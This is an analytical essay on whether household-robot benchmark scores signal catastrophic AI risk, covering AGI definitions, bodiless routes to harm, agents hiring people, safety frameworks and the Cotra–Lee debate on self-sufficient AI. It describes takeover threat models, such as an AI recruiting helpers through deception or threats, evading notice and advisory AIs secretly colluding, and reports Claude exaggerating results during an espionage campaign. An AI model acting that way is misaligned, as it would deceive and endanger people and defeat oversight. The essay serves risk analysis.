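*r*(*G*,*H* given *T*) = [*r*(*G*,*H*) − *r*(*G*,*T*) × *r*(*H*,*T*)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(*G*,*T*)²) × (1 − *r*(*H*,*T*)²)]

Suppose that general and household scores correlate at 0.90, and that each correlates with release date at 0.95. The partial correlation between the scores, controlling for release date, is then (0.90 − 0.9025) ÷ 0.0975, or about −0.03. The 0.90 correlation would therefore be no evidence of a link between the scores beyond both rising over time.

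This doesn't prove there is no link. If general progress were causing household progress at a steady pace, removing the effect of time would also remove the real relationship. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the model while keeping the robot and the tasks the same. The RoboDojo comparisons do this and suggest that general ability matters a good deal for understanding instructions, checking results and correcting mistakes, but much less for precise movement.

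### Definitions of general intelligence

Whether a household score *should* count towards general intelligence depends on the definition. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems by how well they perform across a broad range of mainly cognitive tasks. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult on most of them. They say physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required.

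In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch from their AGI score because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas of cognition, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, based on a leading psychological theory of human abilities. Each area counts for 10%, and GPT-5 scored 57% in total.

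One of the best-known questions on the forecasting site Metaculus is when the first general AI system will be announced. To qualify, a system must pass a long Turing test, do well on exam and programming questions, and be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware. The software still has to control the hardware, but poor hardware can't be the reason it fails. The coffee test also requires both thought and movement.

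These differences affect what a forecast means. A system could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition years before it could build the model car, and a late Metaculus date might reflect slow progress in robotics alone. But some household skills count under all three definitions. Reading a map, inferring which bag contains butter and remembering that the fridge is open are cognitive tasks, even when a robot performs them. Folding the towel neatly counts only if the definition includes physical skills.

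## How an AI without a body could cause a catastrophe

A catastrophe that kills large numbers of people has a physical part, such as the release of a virus or the loss of electricity. An AI without a body can't carry out that part itself, so it depends on people or machines. The four routes below differ mainly in which people or machines the AI depends on.

| Route | Physical step | Who or what performs it |
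|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Equipment such as a circuit breaker switches off or breaks | The equipment itself, on an attacker's commands |
| Help with biological weapons | Making and releasing a pathogen | People with access to a laboratory |
| Automated AI research | Building and powering the computers | Companies that already do this for profit |
| Influence over people | Whatever the persuaded people go on to do | Employees, officials, voters or soldiers |

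None of these routes requires a robot, let alone one that can do household tasks. The evidence that they are realistic is much better for some than for others.

### The remote-worker argument

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI with internet access could do whatever a remote worker can, and get other people to do the rest. He imagines AI that can do roughly any intellectual job a person could do from a computer at home. It could make money, rent servers and recruit human allies through payment, deception or threats. He compares such systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and whose lack of any physical presence on Earth would not be very reassuring.

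The size of that population matters to his argument. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run many copies on the same computers:

number of copies = computation used for training ÷ computation needed to run one copy for a year

Using published estimates, Karnofsky calculates that there could be several hundred million copies of a human-level system developed around 2036, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware. But the number of copies depends heavily on running costs. GPT-6 Astra cost tens of dollars for 38 minutes of work in the BEHAVIOR simulator, and at that price 100 million copies would cost billions of dollars an hour.

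The blog post *Memetic Judo #2* includes a shorter version of the argument, credited to Karl von Wendt. A human dictator can't invade a country alone, so if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI is harmless because it has no hands. But a dictator already has an army that follows orders, and an AI would first have to acquire that kind of power.

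Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems are trying to overthrow humanity, and discusses why they would in later essays. Misuse doesn't require this assumption, because a person intends the harm.

### AI agents that hire people

Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, has tested part of this argument with real businesses. It gave an AI agent called Luna a shop to run in San Francisco and a $100,000 budget. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hired tradespeople for the renovation by writing emails and paying invoices. blooloop's *Andon Market* recounts that Luna also posted job listings, held phone interviews and hired two people to work in the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at a café Andon Labs opened later autonomously advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

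People still helped a good deal. They signed the shop's three-year lease, and Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay.

News coverage sometimes makes the agents sound more independent than they are. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the shop's first dismissal in August. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) describes a more limited role for the AI, Luna. It gave several warnings to an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that the experiment showed how much AI agents struggle to act without direct prompts.

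The agents also make mistakes about the physical world. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent that manages the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Butter-Bench found this kind of practical reasoning lacking, but Mona's mistake did little harm because an AI that hires people gets their common sense as well as their physical labor.

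Agents can also look for workers on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, where people offer to do physical jobs such as making deliveries or checking something in person. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that hundreds of thousands of people were available by March. Demand seems to have been much lower. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers earned nothing in two days. He offered his services for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. After he began applying for jobs, one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

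heise online's *Rent a human* points out that people post requests on the site too, so it is often unclear whether an AI is behind a job. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job posts and found that 99 had come through software channels rather than the ordinary website. That is only a rough guide to the number of agents, because a person can write a script that posts jobs and some agents can use a website. The paper also identified six kinds of abuse among the posts, including credential fraud and impersonation, so some clients were apparently already looking for people to do dishonest work.

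RentAHuman's own profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, mentions data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat. The company has an interest in making the service sound busy.

Together these cases are good evidence that AI agents can find, instruct and pay people to do legal jobs. They are much weaker evidence about jobs that contribute to a catastrophe, because a person who realises what the job is for may refuse or go to the police. *Memetic Judo #2* lists several kinds of people who might help anyway, including some who don't know they are working for an AI and some who want to do harm. Human criminals also have both unwitting and willing helpers. Nobody has shown that an AI could recruit enough such people, or keep them working together, without attracting attention.

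Some sceptics accept much of the argument. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, doubts that an AI could take over the world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. His main doubt is whether anyone would put up with it.

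### Cyberattack

A cyberattack can cause physical damage without a human helper, because the machinery it targets is already connected to a network. In December 2015, for example, human hackers took remote control of circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and switching the breakers by hand. A catastrophe would require damage that repair crews couldn't fix so quickly, or attacks on many systems at once.

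Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. This is one of the best-documented cases of a cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work.

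The aim was espionage, so the attack didn't damage any equipment, and it fell far short of a catastrophe. It took place in September 2025, and current models can do at least as much.

Claude models of the same period did badly on Butter-Bench, which tests delivering butter in an office, but a model could evidently still be useful to professional hackers. Ability at delivery tasks and at hacking may still be related across models, but the level of one was a poor guide to the level of the other.

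### Help with biological weapons

People have to do the physical work of making a biological weapon, which includes obtaining materials, growing cells or microbes, keeping them free of contamination and noticing when something has gone wrong. An AI without a body can advise them, and good enough advice could let many more people succeed at work that now takes years of training.

By 2025, language models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters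 for dangerous topics switched off.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

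The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This is the strongest experimental evidence against the view that language models had already made such work easy for beginners.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but far fewer people in each group succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

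The other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small disadvantage and a substantial advantage. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, which makes it less convincing than a planned one.

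The results only partly support the idea that beginners failed because they lacked manual skill and that physical work is therefore a strong safeguard. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, yet more than half of the people without language models managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. Later models are likely to make such errors of knowledge and reasoning less often.

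On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how to hold a pipette, which is hard to describe in text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photo of their work. Some of the missing benefit may therefore be due to how beginners used the models.

The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors in the areas where the trial's models struggled. The trial therefore can't show that the models of late 2026 are harmless when beginners use them.

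It also can't show how much a trained biologist would gain. The same model could be more useful to an expert, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. But an expert also needs less help and might have succeeded without it. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the work is in the expert's own field.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project or obtain materials without arousing suspicion. It was harder in other ways, because a real group could take longer than eight weeks and include someone with experience.

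People did all the manual work in both groups, so their success rates did not depend on how well robots score on BEHAVIOR. A skilled laboratory robot could matter in future by replacing those people, but laboratory work requires a different ability from housework.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is a more indirect danger, because it could quickly produce AI systems that are much better at hacking or biology. Most of the work is writing code and running experiments on computers. AI companies already pay people to do the physical part, which is making chips, building data centres and supplying them with electricity.

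Measurements from 2025 gave mixed results. In May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and test algorithms, had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, reducing training time by 1%. The improvement was small, but an AI system had helped to speed up the training of its own successors. In July, Becker and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought the tools had saved them time.

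Both results are now well out of date. The PyRUA-REAL experiments in 2026 are a better guide to what agents can do, although their subject was robot control rather than language models. The agents did many of the things that AI researchers do, including giving up on ideas that didn't work.

It is much less certain where full automation would lead. People usually expect each generation of AI to be better at building the next, so that progress speeds up until AI surpasses people at almost everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls this almost the default story of AI progress, but argues that automating research and development is not enough to produce superintelligence. Even if he is right, faster research could still be dangerous, because it could lead sooner to a system that can attack many power grids at once, whether or not that system is superhuman in other fields.

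An AI that runs experiments on a computer doesn't need hands, but the supply of chips and electricity limits how many experiments it can run. That supply depends on factories and power stations, and we can learn very little about it from a robot's score at folding towels.

### Influence over people

An AI that could reliably change people's minds could get them to do anything they are capable of, without needing any physical skill itself. It might persuade an employee to open a secure building, or a government to start a war.

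The largest measurements of AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversations changed opinions more than written messages did. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

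The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and then rated their own agreement with political statements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can shift opinions on policy. It doesn't show that the models could get someone to break the law or betray an employer, which is a far bigger step than changing a rating by a few points.

A comment on Understanding AI, apparently by Lee, gives a reason to doubt that AIs could persuade people. People are easiest to persuade when they trust someone and can meet them face to face, but an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. For example, the agent that sent Reece Rogers ten messages in a day only put him off. But the comment was written when few people talked to chatbots regularly. Many now do so every day, sometimes about very personal matters, so an AI wouldn't necessarily be a stranger to them. Fraudsters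 also deceive people they have never met, and they need only a small fraction of their targets to respond.

An AI can also influence people without persuading them of anything unusual. The baristas in Stockholm work for an agent because they get paid. Ordinary employment is better documented than any special power of persuasion, and it is enough for many physical tasks that look harmless on their own.

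### Lee's case that physical resources limit intelligence

Lee thinks the argument that an AI can get around its lack of a body leaves out a more basic limit. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee expects rapid progress and doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he thinks the book's weakest claim is that such a system would gain enormous power over the physical world.

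Lee first objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a superintelligent AI could understand DNA well enough within a week to design new forms of life. He argues that living things are too complex for anyone to predict, however intelligent. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same in their book about AI models, which engineers grow through training rather than design piece by piece. If even a superintelligent AI can't predict some systems, it would have to test its designs in the real world, which takes time and often goes wrong.

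The sim-to-real gap is a small example of this. X Square Robot had calibrated its simulator against real arms, but it still needed real trials to find out that the simulator was wrong about the glasses task.

Lee also argues that intelligence matters less than resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that turned against people would start with almost nothing, while governments and large companies have money, territory and weapons. He points to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who could build an atomic bomb only because the US government mobilised vast resources. Political leaders stayed in control of the war even though the physicists were cleverer.

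Finally, Lee expects people to have AI on their side. Anyone can avoid losing badly to a chess computer by copying the moves of another one. He thinks the important question is whether the best AI could outwit people advised by the second-best.

A reader commenting on Understanding AI disputed the need for experiments, pointing out that engineers don't build a series of skyscrapers and watch them collapse. They calculate what will happen and normally get a new design right the first time. A reply, apparently also from Lee, said that every simulation relies on simplifying assumptions and that only a physical test can show whether they were the right ones. Both are correct about some technologies. Engineers understand steel beams much better than biologists understand a new organism, because steel beams have been tested for more than a century. An AI would therefore probably save more time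 in fields where people have already collected plenty of data.

Cold Takes answers the point about resources by arguing that companies have strong commercial reasons to run huge numbers of AI systems and put them in charge of important work, possibly including robots and weapons. People could then hand resources to an AI without it having to seize them. The Manhattan Project fits this reply as well as it fits Lee's argument, because a government gave a few scientists access to a whole country's resources in order to get what they could make. The scientists didn't use that access to take power, but most of them didn't want to.

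Karnofsky is also less optimistic about defensive AI, because it would be little help if the AI systems people relied on for advice were secretly cooperating with the attacker. Lee thinks people will probably be able to copy leading models and train the copies to be loyal. Their disagreement is about how reliable such training is, which has nothing to do with bodies or physical resources.

Estimates of these limits are still mostly guesswork. An essay from Epoch AI proposes estimating how long a certain number of AI workers with certain physical equipment would need to develop a specific technology. It adds that almost nobody is doing this.

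Lee's argument is strongest against the claim that an AI could defeat all of humanity within months by inventing new technology. It is weaker against a catastrophe that uses existing technology, particularly if a government or a well-funded group is behind it. Such a group already has the laboratory or the computers, and doesn't need its AI to be ahead of every other AI in the world. Even where Lee is right, the limit he describes is the time and material needed to act in the world, which household robot benchmarks don't measure.

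### What safety frameworks track

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which specify the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The main examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union also has a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with its AI Act. The 2025 versions covered these areas:

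| Document | Main capabilities or risks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, resistance to human control |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

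The lists largely match the four routes that don't require a body. Influence over people appears least consistently, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the 2025 version of its framework. None of the three company frameworks had a category for robots or physical skill. OpenAI also listed areas it was still investigating, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own, but these didn't include robots either.

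The thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set in their frameworks are evidence of what the companies considered most urgent, and the companies know their own models well. The lack of a threshold for robots doesn't prove that physical skill is irrelevant, though. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell systems that work through a computer, so they had little reason to set one. But Google DeepMind makes robot models, and its framework has no such threshold either.

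Besides its four main risks, the EU Code has a longer list of model capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of large-scale risk. The list includes control of physical systems, along with abilities such as long-term planning and the use of software tools. Control of physical systems covers more than robots, since a model that operates a power plant through software also controls a physical system. Developers have to assess the four main risks in every case, whereas control of physical systems is a factor to consider when they identify and analyse risks. A good score on a household robot benchmark could be relevant to that analysis, but the Code doesn't treat physical skill as a catastrophic risk in itself.

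## Which catastrophic risks depend on physical ability

Human extinction is the clearest case of a catastrophe that depends on robots. An AI without a body can do enormous damage while people keep its data centres running, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to replace failed cooling pumps or transformers. To outlast humanity, an AI would need machines that could do this physical work.

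### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The idea of self-sufficient AI comes from METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. Cotra writes that to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace the power grid and their data centers. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources.

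If AI systems were able to run power plants but people still did the work, the AIs might not manage to build the robots they needed before the grid failed. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate their own production soon after AI can do it.

She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. A blackout or a pandemic that kills millions doesn't require self-sufficiency either.

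A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND came to a similar view of extinction, though the team began more sceptical. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

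Nuclear war did not meet the team's standard for an extinction threat, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill close to 100%, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team found that a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

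The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's list of what an AI would need. In slightly simplified form, these are:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. the ability to connect with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under software control
3. a way to keep itself running with no people to maintain it
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and escape notice

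An AI clearly needs physical skill only if it has to survive without people to maintain it. It could gain control of machinery by hacking, or people could hand over control. According to the study, an AI in the pathogen scenario would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Human help would run out as the pandemic spread, while the AI still had to find the survivors.

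The greenhouse gases may be an exception. They stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so an AI indifferent to its own survival might not have to keep working after releasing them. The study's list of minimum requirements for that scenario doesn't include surviving without maintainers.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the study used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over what came next, and could hire people for the physical steps.

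This is a good reason not to treat extinction as the only outcome that matters. The example is less helpful for judging whether an AI would need physical ability, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell. An AI would need people or machines to do what the army did.

### Cotra and Lee on robot bodies

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree much more about AI's physical abilities than about its cognitive ones. Lee had already said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

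Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them is bad. Lee puts more emphasis on their hands. Like Brooks, he thinks they fall far short of human hands in touch and precision.

Good historical evidence supports Cotra's side. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery by remote control. He adds that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work when a good brain controls them. But people used remote control only where nobody could be present, so these cases don't show that such machines could do every job at a reasonable cost.

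Comparing robots with human operators could help show whether the model or the hardware is the limit. If a skilled person can't do a task by remote control either, a better model probably won't be enough. In Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, the model and the human operators both succeeded about 80% of the time, so the model was no longer obviously the weaker part on that task. Many of the remaining failures may have come from the arms or from the operators' inexperience with them.

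Lee doesn't think robots need perfect hands. If they were cheap and reliable but clumsy, they could still do most of the work once people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. He worries more about reliability, energy use and the cost of repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

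Whether a robot pays for itself can depend on repairs. Binder roughly estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the robot took ten times as long as a person, as some household robots do, it would need a little over a year, still a good investment. But Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. By then it would have saved only about $5,000, even at human speed. If each repair cost more than that, the robot would never pay for itself.

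Lee's favourite precedent is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. When he visited six years before the discussion, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. One example can't establish a general rule, especially because lunch delivery has thin profit margins. Companies would have far stronger reasons to automate the production of AI chips, which are scarce.

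### Knowledge, people and routes without robots

A robot with a perfect body might still lack the knowledge a task requires. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that one particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a problem.

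Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks before anyone disappears, because chip production is so profitable. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is convincing for chip plants but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers those plants depend on, where the incentive to automate is weaker. For those suppliers, her argument relies on general-purpose robots that can pick up new tasks.

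They also disagree about how many people a mostly automated economy would still need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she can imagine the number falling to thousands while robots do the rest. Lee can't imagine so few being enough, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there for the 1% of the work that robots can't do.

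Those people wouldn't need much expertise if an AI directed them through cameras and earpieces, though Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of them to sustain a society that way. Cotra thinks the exact number matters a lot. An AI that depends on a million people needs something like a functioning society, but one that depends on a thousand could get by with a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors, so it could be dangerous without being self-sufficient.

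Biology might also let an AI do without robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves and could build what the AI needs. The essay in Planned Obsolescence mentions microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria already do this, so it is physically possible. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way eventually, but he thinks the technology could take decades. He points out that nobody is close to building a bird, even though aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways.

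Household scores are irrelevant to this biological route, because an AI could follow it without robots that can do household tasks such as folding towels, as long as people or laboratory machines did the experiments. Nobody has much evidence about how likely this route is. Cotra considers it hard to rule out but does not think she can forecast it.

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch in robotics. Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies build. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated, but the 2026 results from unfamiliar homes suggest it hasn't. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

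The number of humanoid robots is rising fast, though nobody has an exact count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that companies shipped over 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher figure from a different Chinese industry group. By Lee's own criterion, this growth should move him somewhat towards Cotra's view. But he also wanted evidence on cost and repairs, and shipment figures don't show how many robots are still working a year later.

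### What housework has in common with running a power station

Some parts of the work that self-sufficient AI would have to do resemble housework more than others:

| Necessary work | What household tests share with it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mining quartz and metals | Finding the way around an unfamiliar place | Heavy machinery and rough ground |
| Running chip plants | Following many steps in the right order | Extreme precision and tacit knowledge of particular machines |
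| Keeping the power on | Noticing a problem and responding in time | Finding faults in complex equipment |
| Repairing robots | Grasping and inserting parts | Diagnosing wear and making replacements |

Household tests are most relevant when they measure transfer, the ability to handle situations absent from the training data. Self-sufficient AI would constantly need this ability to deal with broken equipment and awkward spaces, and a robot that copes with an unfamiliar bedroom has a little of it. Learning from few demonstrations and recovering from mistakes also matter, because after a disaster there would be no people to provide more demonstrations or fix the robot's mistakes.

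Most benchmarks test these abilities only weakly. BEHAVIOR supplies 200 demonstrations of each chore and then tests the same chores in the same houses. A robot could score very well and still be unable to respond when a pump failed in a way it had never seen. Epoch AI's reviewers proposed a much more relevant test, in which a robot must learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations.

Household tests also leave out endurance. A trial lasts minutes or hours, and afterwards an engineer can charge the robot, tighten a joint or replace a finger. A population of robots with no engineers would have to do all of this itself. One way to express the requirement is

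replacement ratio = hours a robot works before it wears out ÷ robot hours needed to replace it

where the hours needed include the robot's share of the mining, chip-making, power supply and repairs. Above 1, the population can grow, and below 1 it dies out. Suppose that a robot works for 10,000 hours and that replacing it takes 4,000. The ratio is then 2.5. If the robots took four times as long over every task, replacement would take 16,000 hours and the ratio would fall to about 0.6.

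These numbers are invented, but they show why speed could decide whether self-sufficiency is possible, even though it hardly matters for a household robot whose owner is out. Household scores give some information about how often robots succeed and how long tasks take, but almost none about how long robots last. Success at tidying toys may also be a poor guide to success at replacing a motor.

The robots that a self-sufficient AI would need may not look like household robots. Binder expects the workforce of an automated economy to consist mostly of robotic arms in factories, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. Such an economy would grow just as fast if AI couldn't replace babysitters. Engineers could also redesign workplaces to suit the robots, for instance by mounting a tool directly on a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip a handle. AI might therefore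 become self-sufficient without ever becoming good at housework.

### Whether household scores would rise too late

If AI systems take over AI research first, robots could stay clumsy until shortly before they become extremely capable. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses three milestones to describe how this might happen. AI research reaches "adequacy" when AI systems could make at least some progress with no people involved. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when progress would speed up if the people left.

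She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. By then, AI systems could probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than they need today, including controlling robots, mining and making semiconductors. Self-sufficiency would then mainly require using the AIs in enough places and building enough machines for them to control.

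Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, has a similar view. In an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), he imagines connecting existing robots such as Tesla's Optimus to a data centre full of superintelligent systems that control their arms. He thinks these systems would learn to do this very quickly, since by definition they would need no more data than people do. Binder argues, without assuming superintelligence, that an AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, so it could operate a machine too.

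This argument is partly true by definition, since an AI that learns everything as efficiently as a person will learn to use a robot that efficiently too. It is unclear whether automated research would produce such an AI, or one that excels at code and mathematics but is still poor at physical tasks.

Recent results support the argument for some skills. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 had almost no success, while GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, beat every trained policy on average. So a general model's robot skills can improve suddenly, and a low score from a few months ago may be out of date.

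Robots have improved much less at tasks that require precise contact. Two agents using Astra spent ten days trying to plug in a network cable and never produced a program that could do it without help. Faster AI research might solve this with better training methods, but part of the solution could be better fingers and sensors, which somebody has to design, build and test. In that case, household scores would rise gradually after AI research was automated, and delicate chores would improve last.

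Whether the signal comes too late also depends on the risk. Suppose AI research is fully automated in 2028, AI systems learn to control robots well a year later, and factories then need five years to build enough robots for AI to be self-sufficient. Scores on a household benchmark would show the change in 2029, because one good robot is enough to set a record. That would be too late to warn of automated research or the hacking that could follow from it, but five years before AI could do without people.

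Household scores could therefore be a late signal of AI dangers that don't require a body, but an early signal of AI self-sufficiency. The scores have already risen considerably, though no one has fully automated AI research. If robots became reliable in unfamiliar homes while AI research still depended on people, Cotra's order of events would be wrong.

### How long it takes to build the robots

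The length of that warning depends on how fast robots can be manufactured. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) give the basic objection to a sudden robot takeover, which is that robots are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy software. A new model could be running in thousands of data centres within a day, but that wouldn't increase the number of robots.

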